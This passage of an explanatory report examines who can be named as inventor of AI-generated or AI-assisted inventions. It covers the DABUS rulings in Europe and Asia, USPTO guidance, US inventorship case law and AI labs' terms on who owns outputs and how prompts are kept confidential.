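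The judges reviewed Swiss and German legal scholarship and found that scholars disagree about who counts as the inventor. Some favour the person who assembles the data in a special way, and others favour the user who gives the system a problem. Most favour the person who notices the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found that view understandable, since patentability depends on the result and accidental discoveries can be patented. They were not persuaded that paying for the system is enough to make someone the inventor.

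Thaler maintained that DABUS had produced the inventions without him setting it a problem. The office replied that this was technically impossible, but did not explain which human contributions must have been involved. The judges doubted Thaler's account but did not settle the question. Nobody disputed that he had supplied data, helped train the system and sent the result to his patent attorneys. The judges inferred from this that he had received the finished solutions and recognised that they were inventions, and they considered his influence sufficient overall.

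There is little evidence that Thaler recognised the invention. The judges quoted his statement that DABUS had turned its chains of concepts into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". This shows that he passed the text on, but not that he saw what was inventive in it.

The judges accepted only Thaler's last choice, which was to name himself as inventor if he could not name DABUS or leave the inventor unnamed, so they ordered him to pay five-sixths of the costs. They also saw no sign that Swiss legislators wanted to change the rule. A government review in February 2025 had found no need to regulate AI in patent law, reasoning that rapid growth in applications for AI-based inventions suggested that the system was working.

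### The European appeal of 2026

In Europe, Thaler tried naming himself as inventor while crediting DABUS in a divisional application for the container. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026) records how each version failed.

The official form named Thaler as the inventor. An addendum stated that a machine called DABUS had conceived the invention, and that Thaler was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". The Board found that the two documents, read together, contradicted each other, so an examiner could not tell whom Thaler was naming. An English judge had reached the same finding about a similar addendum five months earlier.

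A softer addendum stated that Thaler had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention. Thaler argued that the German judges had accepted this wording. The Board doubted that "caused to conceive" was a fair translation of the German phrase, which refers to prompting a machine to generate something. It also noted that, according to the addendum, DABUS had identified what was new and important in the container, which the Board called the core work of an inventor.

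The European and Swiss proceedings contain incompatible accounts of who noticed the container's merits, and each body decided on the material it had. Thaler filed the softer addendum with the EPO on 4 October 2024. On 28 October he signed the declaration from which the Swiss judges inferred that he had recognised the invention himself.

Thaler then entered the exact German wording on the European form. The Board refused this too, partly because that form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor. The German form had included a separate statement that the inventor was the applicant.

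In January 2026, three weeks before the hearing, he submitted a form naming only himself. The Board accepted that this might, at first sight, solve the problem, but refused to admit the form because it came too late. Examiners had twice invited him to file a new request during the earlier proceedings, but he had declined. He explained that he had written the addenda partly because falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions. The Board dismissed the appeal, but a further divisional application is already on file, according to the blog Just Patent Law (2026).

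The Board reasoned that the convention does not exclude AI-generated inventions but does require a human inventor, so these inventions would be unpatentable if no person could count as their inventor. It added that developing an invention with AI always involves some human input, so it is possible in principle to identify a person who made a causal contribution. It declined to decide how large that contribution must be.

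The argument assumes that the convention's drafters would have wanted patents in these cases. The Japanese judges faced a similar gap in their statute and concluded instead that such inventions were unpatentable until legislators acted. The Board also cited the German ruling as saying that the type and intensity of the human contribution were "not of decisive importance". The German judges meant that they could decide their case without settling whether any human contribution would be enough.

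### Why the EPO takes the applicant's word

Under Rule 19 of the European Patent Convention's implementing regulations, the European Patent Office (EPO) does not verify the inventor's name. The convention treats the applicant as entitled to the patent during EPO proceedings, and national courts decide disputes over who owns the invention.

The Federal Court of Justice explained that the similar German rule exists to prevent delays to applications. Someone who believes they are the true inventor can sue to have the application transferred or demand that the name be corrected. An examiner reading a description of an electrolyte would have no good way to learn which chemist thought of it, but a chemist left off the form would know and have a motive to complain.

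This arrangement depends on a wronged person who can bring a claim. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that the logic fails when an AI system did the work, because the system cannot bring one. A false name then harms no omitted inventor, and the people who know it is false usually work for the applicant. The EPO's formal check therefore mostly catches applicants who volunteer that a machine was responsible. The law firm CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* draws the practical lesson that an application should name a human inventor without any commentary that contradicts the name. Such an application passes the formal check, but that doesn't make the named person the inventor.

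### Guidance on AI-assisted inventions in Asia

China's revised patent examination guidelines, in effect from 1 January 2026, explicitly require the inventor to be a natural person and bar applicants from naming an AI system (China IP Law Update, *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination*, 2025). Under the regulations, the inventor is a person who made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. Examiners generally do not check this unless there is evidence that the named person does not qualify. That exception gives them more room to question inventorship than the EPO has. A press release crediting a discovery to a company's AI agents could conceivably be such evidence.

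*Outline of Patent Applications for AI-related Inventions in China*, from AIPPI, an international association of patent specialists, describes the four types of application in the Chinese office's separate guidance on AI. They cover AI models themselves, the use of those models in particular fields, AI-assisted inventions, and AI-generated inventions. A person who made a creative contribution to an AI-assisted invention may be its inventor. The National Law Review reports that an AI cannot be the inventor of an AI-generated invention because it cannot hold civil rights. A person who contributed nothing creative would not meet the definition of an inventor either, so such inventions seem to have no one who can be named.

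China's patent office refused Thaler's DABUS application and upheld the refusal on re-examination, and his challenge is pending in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. China's highest court has reinforced the rule that an inventor must be human, according to *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, published by the patent news site ip fray. Chinese judges have yet to decide how much a person must contribute to qualify as an inventor, and the site expects future litigation to test that standard.

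South Korea's patent office is more immediately worried about a flood of applications written with AI's help. In June 2026 it published a guide to proper filing that aims to curb indiscriminate AI-generated applications. Applicants must show good faith, and AI-assisted work can be patented only if a person made a meaningful creative contribution, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *AI patent applications require meaningful human creative contribution*.

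In Japan, the government has taken up the question since the High Court's ruling, and the Cabinet Office has published an Intellectual Property Strategic Program (Yabe, 2025, *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*). A later study for the Japan Patent Office uses the program's distinction between inventions made using AI, such as a drug that AI helped to develop more efficiently, and inventions that an AI generates autonomously. It compares the law on both in Japan, the United States, Europe, Germany, China and South Korea. Japan's courts have ruled only on the autonomous kind, so the DABUS case does not establish how much a chemist must have done for a Japanese company to name them as the inventor of an AI-assisted drug.

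## How much a person must contribute when AI does the inventing

In the United States, a chemist who used AI agents to find a compound is its inventor if the chemist conceived it. Courts developed the test for conception in disputes between people, and the USPTO has already changed its position once on how to apply that test when AI supplied some of the ideas.

### The test for a single inventor

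The leading case, *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), concerned AZT, the first approved drug for HIV. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with AZT, an existing compound. They sent samples to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where researchers found that it worked against the virus in human cells. Two makers of generic drugs later argued that the NIH researchers were inventors too, and that the patents were invalid without their names. The Federal Circuit disagreed for most of the patents. It held that inventors don't have to know their invention will work, and that the company's scientists had the whole idea before the NIH confirmed it.

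An inventor must have the idea so clearly in mind that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. In its 2025 guidance, the USPTO says the inventor must know every limitation of the claimed invention and be able to describe it in detail. Claims are the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what the owner can stop others from doing, and a limitation is any feature included in a claim. For an electrolyte, the limitations might be the elements in the compound and the permitted proportions of each.

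In chemistry and biology, results can be so unpredictable that an inventor has no definite idea of a compound, and so has not conceived it, until an experiment succeeds. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), a researcher hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size. The Federal Circuit held that this hope was not conception, because he had no good reason to expect the result. An accidental creation also does not count as conception unless someone recognises it.

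It is hard to predict how well a new solid will conduct lithium ions, so a lab could argue that its chemist conceived the electrolyte by making and measuring it. But the people in the older cases had themselves chosen what to make.

### The test for several inventors

When several people worked on an invention, courts use three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a dispute over an artificial lens for the eye. Each inventor must have:

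1. contributed in some significant manner to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice, which means making it and showing that it works;
2. made a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
3. done more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these factors is not an inventor. In *HIP v. Hormel* (2023), a company said that one of its people had contributed the idea of preheating bacon in an infrared oven. The Federal Circuit found this contribution insignificant, partly because the patent's description mentioned that oven only once, as an alternative to a microwave. The first factor mentions reduction to practice to cover the unpredictable fields described above. A person who only tests somebody else's finished idea is not an inventor.

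Joint inventors can contribute unequally, and none of them needs to have had the whole idea as long as they had all of it between them. This works when all of them are people, but if a chemist supplies half of the idea and an AI system supplies the rest, nobody can claim to have invented the AI system's half.

### The guidance of 2024 and 2025

USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) applied the *Pannu* factors, which are used to assess joint inventorship. A person working alone with an AI system had to contribute significantly to every claim, much as if the system were a second inventor. The office accepted that an AI system might make contributions that would qualify a human as an inventor. Its stated aim was to reward human ingenuity while avoiding "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

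In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that document entirely. It reasoned that the *Pannu* factors determine which people count as joint inventors, and since an AI system cannot be a joint inventor, a person working alone with one raises no question of joint inventorship. The office now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and applies the ordinary test of whether the person conceived the invention.

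Read literally, the 2025 rule is stricter than the 2024 guidance for a chemist working alone. The chemist must now conceive the whole invention, whereas a significant part was enough before. Crouch (2025), in *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy*, saw a conceptual problem in the earlier approach because it allowed patents on inventions that people had only partly conceived.

The 2025 document also contains reasoning that is much more generous to human inventors. It says AI systems may "generate ideas" while remaining tools, and it cites the Supreme Court's 1853 ruling on Samuel Morse's telegraph, which held that an inventor may take information from books or from conversation with experts. If an AI system's output is treated like a book, a chemist who reads and understands the system's formula for a new compound might have the whole idea from that moment.

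American courts hold that someone who learns a complete invention from another person has derived it and is not its inventor. I think the most important question the 2025 guidance leaves open is whether the same rule applies when the source is a machine.

Under the 2024 guidance, a person who merely recognised that an AI's output was an invention was not necessarily an inventor, particularly when its usefulness would be apparent to any skilled person. The 2025 document has an equivalent passage only for plants, where the applicant must have helped to create the new variety, not just noticed and propagated it. By contrast, the Swiss judges who accepted Thaler as an inventor relied largely on his having recognised DABUS's output as an invention.

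### The electrolyte at three levels of human input

Suppose a chemist types one line asking the agents for a better solid electrolyte, and they return a compound. The chemist would not qualify as an inventor under either version of the guidance, because the prompt gave a goal but no solution. The Federal Circuit applied the same principle in *In re Verhoef* (2018), which concerned a dog harness. Verhoef saw that a cord needed to connect to the dog's toes, but another person, Lamb, suggested how to connect it, so Verhoef was not the sole inventor. The court also declined to endorse his argument that he had kept "intellectual domination" over the project, so supervising the agents would not make the chemist an inventor either.

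The lab could still argue that the chemist conceived the compound when reading the result or confirming it in the laboratory. This argument looks weak, because it could make the first person to open the file an inventor.

Now suppose the chemist starts with a hypothesis and tells the agents to search one family of lithium chlorides, replacing some of the metal with another that carries a higher charge. The crystal then needs fewer lithium ions, which leaves gaps for the remaining ions to move through. The chemist sets limits on the proportions, and the agents find the best proportions within them.

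The result depends on the wording of the claim. If the patent claims the whole family, the chemist probably had that idea before the search began and so qualifies as an inventor under both the 2024 and 2025 guidance. If it claims only the best composition, the 2024 guidance helps the chemist, because a prompt written to draw out a particular solution could count as a significant contribution. The 2025 guidance is less favorable, because the chemist did not know the exact proportions until the agents supplied them.

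The lab would reply that finding the best point within a range is routine work for a skilled person. A competitor would point to the amount of work involved. The search Fei and colleagues described took 352 samples, which is hard to call routine. Claiming the whole family avoids this dispute, but a single earlier compound in the family can defeat the claim.

商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, makes a similar distinction with a medical example. Giving an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and telling it to find genes that meet set conditions is good evidence that the system was carrying out a person's instructions. Asking it to find possible treatments in all available cancer data is not good evidence of this, and the person would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

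At the third level, the agents propose forty compositions and the chemist makes them all. One conducts well but breaks down when it touches the battery's lithium electrode. The chemist works out why and adds a little fluorine, which prevents the breakdown. The chemist conceived the modified compound and so should pass under either version. A claim that also covered the agents' original compound would still be open to challenge.

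If the chemist had only picked the best of the forty, the result would be harder to predict. A survey of older cases by the law firm Sterne Kessler includes two with different outcomes. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, the researcher who first confirmed that a compound was active was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived its structure. The researcher who identified the active structure in *Bergendahl v. Sasai* was the inventor, because nobody had yet conceived it.

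No person had conceived any of the agents' forty compounds, which seems to favour the chemist. But neither case involved a machine that had already written down the structure, and a judge could treat the machine's record as equivalent to an earlier conception.

*Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020) also helps the chemist somewhat. One researcher used an automated database search to identify a protein's sequence, then showed by experiment that several kinds of tumour make the protein. The Federal Circuit held that this made him a joint inventor of a cancer treatment, although he had not thought of the treatment itself. However, his human co-inventors supplied the rest of the idea, and the chemist has no human co-inventors.

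Understanding why a candidate works may matter more than choosing it. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that an engineer who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has in substance described the invention as the law requires. Someone who took the top entry in a ranked list would struggle to give that explanation.

The people who built the agents have a claim to inventorship only in unusual cases. Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, someone who designed or trained a system to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem could be an inventor, but merely owning or overseeing the system was not enough. The USPTO has since withdrawn that guidance. Under the ordinary test for inventorship, the builders would need to have had the compound itself in mind.

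Many real projects move between these levels from day to day, which makes it even harder to tell where an idea came from. Because of this difficulty, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) conclude in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions alike. That would be practical, but a court applying the conception test cannot do it, because the test depends on what was in a person's mind.

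### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, raises the same questions in a real case. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify both the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and a new molecule that blocks it. The company's scientists directed the software to chosen regions of the enzyme, then made and tested the structures it proposed. In September 2026 Insilico announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, so disputes over the drug's patents could soon involve a great deal of money.

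Any American patent on rentosertib has to name people as inventors, because the USPTO rejects every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The people named have declared themselves inventors, but that is not evidence that any of them thought of the molecule before the software did.

The answer could also differ between claims. For a claim to the molecule, Insilico could point to its scientists' choice of binding region and their testing, which puts them somewhere between the chemist with a hypothesis and the chemist who selected from a list. A claim to treating the disease by blocking TNIK would be harder to defend if the scientists had asked only for a promising target and the software had named one. Sterne Kessler leaves open the question of who or what invented rentosertib. To answer it, a court would need laboratory records and testimony about who proposed which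 change to the structure.

### Why the patent office rarely asks

The USPTO presumes that an application names the right inventors, so a lab would probably not face questions about inventorship when it files. According to the law firm Renner Otto's *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, the office will handle such questions "basically by ignoring them".

Crouch, a law professor who writes the patent blog Patently-O, calls this a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. In his view, an applicant can get past *Thaler v. Vidal* by having anyone close to the invention sign the inventor's oath, and can always find someone willing to do so.

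The USPTO defends the change as a return to a single standard for all inventions, whatever tools the inventors used. It also says the guidance carries out Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which told agencies to revise the previous administration's policies so that they promote American leadership in AI.

Crouch is right about the temptation, but the presumption was already in the 2024 guidance, which said that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship. The 2024 guidance also told examiners to reject a claim if the evidence showed that no person had contributed enough, and reminded them that they could ask the applicant for information. The 2025 guidance drops those instructions to examiners.

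Applicants still owe the patent office a duty of candour, so a chemist who knows that the AI agents did everything must disclose this, but, as in Europe, the people who know usually work for the applicant.

The guidance doesn't bind judges. The 2024 version lasted 21 months, and a patent can last 20 years, so a lab may have to defend its patent long after the patent office has changed its policy again. As of mid-November 2026, judges had not ruled on the approach that treats AI as a tool, according to the Nixon Peabody alert that 商傳媒 reported, so the question that *Thaler v. Vidal* left open remains unresolved.

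### How the wrong name can destroy a patent

The question will likely reach the courts when a patent owner sues a competitor and the competitor argues that no person conceived the invention. In *AI and Patentability*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects challengers to make this argument as AI systems become more autonomous. The competitor would have to prove this defense by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than courts use in most civil disputes.

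An American patent must name everyone who invented what it claims. Mistakes in the names can usually be corrected under section 256 of the patent statute. The USPTO can correct them if everyone involved applies, and a court can do so after giving notice and a hearing to "all parties concerned". Since 2011 the owner has not had to show that the mistake was innocent.

The Federal Circuit's ruling in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, on 2 April 2026, shows the limit of that forgiveness. Fortress Iron, which sells railings, developed ready-made panels of cable railing with help from Lin and Huang, two employees of a Chinese company that handled quality control. Both suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables, but Fortress's patents did not name them. When Fortress sued a competitor, it conceded that both were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him as an inventor, but Huang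 had left his job years earlier and nobody could find him.

Fortress argued that the court could add Huang's name without notifying him because he had no financial stake in the patents. The judges held that an omitted co-inventor is a party concerned whatever his financial interest, and that a patent cannot be corrected without notice to him. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that inventors "are where it all begins", even if they later assign their rights. Since no one could correct the patents, they were invalid.

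In May, Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the court to reconsider. Fortress argued that Huang's rights had passed to his employer under Chinese law and then to Fortress by assignment, and that the ruling gives every co-inventor a "kill switch" over a patent that someone else owns. Under the ruling, it argued, an inventor who moved to a competitor could destroy the patent by refusing to be named. Fortress also reported that it had since found Huang and asked the USPTO to add his name.

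The case did not involve AI, but several law firms have extended it to AI. Sterne Kessler warns that if an AI system supplied a significant part of the idea, the list of inventors would be wrong and nobody could correct it, because only a missing human inventor can, even in principle, be added later. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) also warns patent owners about AI contributions in light of the ruling. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* concludes instead that the only coherent course is to treat AI as a tool, so that there is no missing inventor to add.

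Volpe Koenig has the better reading of the statute. The statute defines inventors as individuals, so omitting an AI system does not make the list of inventors incomplete. But a competitor could still challenge the patent by showing that the named chemist conceived only part of the claimed invention and that no other person supplied the rest. There would then be no one to add as an inventor, and a court might follow *Fortress Iron* and hold the patent invalid.

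Before a patent issues, the applicant can delete a claim that no person conceived. After it issues, according to the Nixon Peabody alert, *Fortress Iron* suggests that a single such claim could be a "poison pill" that invalidates the patent's other claims, including those that people did conceive. No court has yet held this for an AI-assisted invention, but the risk is a reason for the lab to claim the agents' compound and the chemist's improved version in separate patents.

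Uncertainty over who contributed what to an invention can cost a lab money even if nobody sues, because a buyer or licensee can offer less for its patents without meeting a court's standard of proof. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should treat this uncertainty as a separate risk when they price AI-assisted inventions.

### Prompt logs as evidence

AI agents usually leave a detailed record of what people asked and what the system answered, but according to IPWatchdog, this record often doesn't settle who conceived an invention. A prompt shows which problem a person wanted to solve, not that they had solved it. An output shows that the system produced something, which somebody may have read, but it doesn't show that anyone understood it. A company can therefore have thousands of pages documenting activity without any proof of conception.

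The record can also hurt the patent's owner, because a competitor can obtain it in a lawsuit and it may show that the compound's formula first appeared in an agent's answer to a one-line request. IPWatchdog recommends that the inventor write a dated statement at the time, describing the solution and saying plainly what the AI system did and did not contribute. It warns that a claim to have worked unaided is worse than no statement if other records contradict it.

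The same article recommends keeping a record of the options the inventor rejected and the reasons, because companies usually save only the winning design. For the electrolyte, a note explaining why 39 of the 40 compounds would fail in a battery would be better evidence of conception than the full transcript of the search.

Keeping few records of how an invention was conceived is risky, though an owner who expects to be sued might see some benefit in it. Records too sparse to show who conceived the invention may also be too sparse for a competitor to prove that the named inventor did not. But the named inventor would still have to testify under oath about how the idea arose, and in *Fortress Iron* the missing inventors came to light only after the lawsuit had begun.

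## Who owns what a customer finds with a lab's model

A battery maker searching for an electrolyte could pay OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model, have its own chemist write the prompts and receive the compound as an answer. Patent law gives neither company a right to the compound unless a person conceived it. The labs' terms of service settle some of the remaining ownership questions, but only between the lab and its customer.

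### What the terms give the customer

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers own the model's outputs "as between the parties", and Anthropic assigns them its "right, title and interest (if any)" in those outputs. OpenAI uses nearly the same words in the May 2025 version of its agreement for businesses, and the clause also appears in the January 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Individual users get the same assignment under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Google (2026) promises less in its general terms. It "won't claim ownership" of original content that people generate with its services, but it doesn't transfer anything to them.

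Both OpenAI and Anthropic write "hereby assigns", the immediate wording that prevailed over Stanford's promise to assign later in the dispute with Roche, so any right they held in an output would pass to the customer at once. The words "if any" matter because the labs would rarely hold a patent right to pass on. Nobody at OpenAI thought of the battery maker's compound, and the British courts held that owning a machine does not give title to what it invents. The battery maker therefore receives no patent right from OpenAI and still has to find an inventor among its own staff.

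The assignment is still useful to a customer that does have an inventor. Suppose the battery maker's chemist conceives an improved version of the compound and the company patents it. The assignment makes it much harder for the lab to claim co-ownership later, as Roche did. The customer needs the patent to stop a rival from buying the battery, analysing it and copying the compound, because the rival has signed no contract.

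OpenAI forbids individual users to "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not". A user who got a complete compound from ChatGPT and then swore to have invented it would seem to break both that rule and the patent statute. OpenAI's list of restrictions for businesses does not include the rule.

Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* include a rule for Co-Scientist, a system of several agents that proposes research ideas. Customers may not use its suggestions without their own review, testing, "meaningful modification, and adaptation". Under a literal reading, the battery maker could not use a suggested compound unchanged. A chemist who followed the rule would have a better claim to inventorship, but only of the changes, and a token change would do little to strengthen it. Google presents the rule as a safeguard for research, without mentioning patents.

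Google has loosened its terms for Co-Scientist. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) required customers to get Google's written permission before using Co-Scientist commercially or showing its output to a third party, which, read literally, would include a patent office. To publish work based on it, customers had to cite Google's paper and get Google's agreement, for which an email was enough. The current terms exempt Co-Scientist from the first two limits and have dropped the publishing clause.

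### Similar answers and forbidden uses

Another battery maker may ask the same model a similar question. OpenAI warns business customers that output may not be unique, and that output generated for others does not belong to them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), for developers who build on its Gemini models, go further and reserve the right to generate the same or similar content for others. The May 2025 version kept that clause. Anthropic's section on customer content has no such clause, but it doesn't promise exclusivity either.

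If two companies get the same compound from a lab's model, neither has a complaint against the lab. They are in the same position as two firms whose chemists made the same discovery. Keeping the compound secret would not help much, because anyone with an account might repeat the search.

A third company may also already hold a patent on the compound. Anthropic defends business customers against claims that an output violates somebody's intellectual property, but not where the claim arises from "the practice of a patented invention contained in an Output". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have no such exception for patents. But they exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, and an electrolyte is useful only when combined with the rest of a battery. With either lab's model, the battery maker would probably have to pay for its own patent search and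 bear the cost if the search missed something.

The labs do restrict how customers may use their AI services and output to develop competing products or other AI. OpenAI bars businesses from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products, with some exceptions. Anthropic bars them from using its services to build a competing product, including by training a competing model. Google's restriction is the broadest. Its general terms forbid using AI-generated content from its services "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology", whether or not the result competes with Google.

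These bans matter little to a battery maker, but a start-up whose agents found a better way to train models would own the text describing the method and be barred from using it to compete with the lab that supplied the agents. The contract gives the lab some of the protection of a patent without requiring an inventor, publication or an examiner, and it has no 20-year limit. But it binds only customers, so it would not stop a stranger from using the method after reading about it in the start-up's publication.

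### OpenAI's proposal to share in discoveries

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company could earn more than a usage fee from discoveries. Her *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) set out how OpenAI expected its revenue to grow. *OpenAI’s 2026 ‘focus’ is ‘practical adoption’* (Peters, 2026) quoted its controversial sentence about science, drug discovery, energy and finance: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created."

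On OpenAI's podcast, Friar gave the example of a customer using OpenAI's technology to find a successful drug. OpenAI might then get "a licensed portion of all its sales", according to *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*, a report on the episode. At a panel in Davos, Friar spoke of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered", The Information reported. Its headline said that OpenAI planned to take a cut of its customers' discoveries.

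Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of whatever an ordinary user found with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said large organisations had expressed interest in partnerships based on licences or intellectual property, but "that's not something we're doing today". He added that any future deal would be a custom agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. Armstrong, in *OpenAI’s real IP play*, also thought OpenAI was not after people's prompts, but worried that such partnerships would make large companies dependent on OpenAI.

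A drug company can promise a lab 2% of a drug's sales whether or not it holds a patent. But those sales are worth much less if competitors can copy the drug, and a license to the drug is worth little if nobody has an exclusive right to it. A lab with such a deal would therefore want its customer's chemists to qualify as inventors, and would have a reason to play down its model's role to protect the patent. This is an inference from the law, and nobody at OpenAI has described the plan in those terms.

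The case for this arrangement is that the lab shares the risk. A small biotech company could get expensive computing for little or nothing and pay only if a drug succeeds. Friar called this "great alignment" with the customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further. He thought that discovery at the frontier would need so much capital that OpenAI might act as an investor in some cases (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, Semafor).

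Albergotti did not expect drug companies to agree. AI-designed drugs do better than others in phase 1 trials, which test safety, but according to Albergotti, they are no more likely to win approval. The bottleneck is clinical trials, whose costs keep rising. Albergotti compared the offer to giving Stephen King Microsoft Word for free in return for royalties on his next book.

The comparison with Word understates the models' contribution, since Word doesn't suggest plots. Albergotti's point about bargaining power is stronger. A company that will spend years testing a molecule has little reason to give away part of the proceeds for one early step, particularly if another lab will do the same step for a fee. The objection is weaker against Altman's version, because an investor who helps pay for the trials is funding the expensive part.

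OpenAI does not appear to have announced a deal of this kind since. Its standard service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, give it no share of customers' revenue.

### Prompts and trade secrets

To get a useful answer, the battery maker's chemist may have to tell the model things competitors would like to know, such as which compounds have already failed. If the company relies on secrecy, it matters whether the lab has promised to keep those prompts confidential, which depends on the type of account.

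| Account | May the company use prompts and answers for training? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | No | Anthropic must treat them as the customer's confidential information |
| OpenAI, business | Only if the customer agrees | OpenAI deletes them within 30 days after the contract ends, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, individual | Yes, unless the user opts out | Chats that the user rates, or that safety review flags, go into training anyway |
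| OpenAI, individual | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opting out may make answers less tailored |
| Google, paid Gemini API, 2024 terms | No | Google may store them briefly |
| Google, free Gemini API, 2024 terms | Yes | Human reviewers may read them |

Google warns users of the free service in writing not to submit confidential information. If a chemist pastes unpublished test results into it anyway, a rival accused of stealing the secret could argue that the chemist's company had not kept it confidential. That argument might fail, because one careless prompt doesn't make the results public. It would be stronger if the company had known that its staff did this routinely and had done nothing about it.

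Business terms give much better protection, though with some gaps. Anthropic's duty of confidentiality excludes information that it develops without using the customer's information, so Anthropic would not breach the agreement if its model independently found the same compound for someone else. Both Anthropic and OpenAI may disclose content when a court orders it. Anthropic's duty continues after the contract ends. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement does not list confidentiality among the provisions that survive termination, but OpenAI's duty to delete content makes this less serious.

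The largest gap in customers' protection is the limit on damages. Anthropic excludes lost profits and limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI allows claims for lost profits if it breaches confidentiality, but applies a similar 12-month cap unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A battery maker that spent $50,000 on access last year might recover at most $50,000 for a leaked formula worth millions. Large customers can presumably negotiate better terms.

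### The text between the prompt and the answer

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the labs show customers little or none of the original text. Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, asked who owns that reasoning. OpenAI's promises about ownership and training cover "Input" and "Output", and Fish argued that the reasoning may be neither. Fish compared the lab to a consultant who reads a client's confidential forecast, fills a notebook with calculations, hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. Anthropic charges for reasoning that customers never see and returns the raw version encrypted so that only Anthropic can decode it.

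Fish has a commercial interest in this worry, since Fish runs a software company that sells products designed to work without the cloud. But the worry is based on a fair reading of the contracts. OpenAI's agreement refers to Output that customers "receive", which doesn't fit hidden text well. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services", which could include the reasoning but doesn't clearly do so.

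The notebook comparison leaves out the duty of confidentiality. If the hidden text repeats the customer's failed experiments, those facts are still the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may use them only to carry out the agreement. The contracts are less clear about anything new in the reasoning, such as an explanation of why 39 of 40 compounds would break down. Such an explanation could be worth nearly as much as the compound that works. Fish's argument is about gaps in the contracts' wording and does not show that either company trains on this text.

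The hidden text could also matter in a patent lawsuit. It may show that the model had reached the compound before the chemist suggested anything, or that the chemist's suggestion changed the model's direction. The battery maker would have to defend its chemist's claim to inventorship without having read some of the best evidence, while the lab might still have a copy.

### When the lab runs the agents itself

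A lab that runs its own agents avoids most of these problems. It doesn't send its prompts to an outside company, and it can read all of the agents' reasoning. If the agents find a better training method, the lab can use it to build its next model, whereas its contracts forbid customers from using such a method to build a competing model.

The lab has no better claim to a patent than its customer had. If the lab does get one, its model might later describe the patented compound to a customer. The lab's terms assign the customer all the lab's rights in the output, so the customer might argue that these included the patent. The lab would probably win, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve any intellectual property they have not expressly granted, and the output is text describing the compound.

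Without a patent, the lab can keep exclusive control of the compound only by keeping it secret, and selling access to the same model makes that harder. A customer who asks the model for a better electrolyte may get the same compound. The customer would own that answer under the lab's terms and could publish it. To protect the discovery, the lab would have to delay releasing the model or stop it from answering that kind of question.

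## Whether AI-made inventions need patents to reach the market

If a lab can neither patent its electrolyte nor keep it secret, competitors can copy it. That is bad for the lab, but the public loses only if the compound never gets into a battery. This could happen if, without the prospect of a patent, nobody pays to find the compound or to turn it into a product.

*AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023) considers whether inventions that a machine makes entirely by itself should be patentable. It finds a weak case for patents as an incentive to create these inventions, and a stronger one for patents as an incentive to bring them to market.

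### Paying for the discovery

The usual argument for patents is that inventors have research costs to recover and copiers don't, but when AI does the inventing, those costs may be small. De Rassenfosse and colleagues assume that a machine can invent at no cost apart from computing, and point out that machines need no incentive to work. If the lab's agents find the electrolyte over a weekend, ten years of exclusive sales is an excessive reward for the search.

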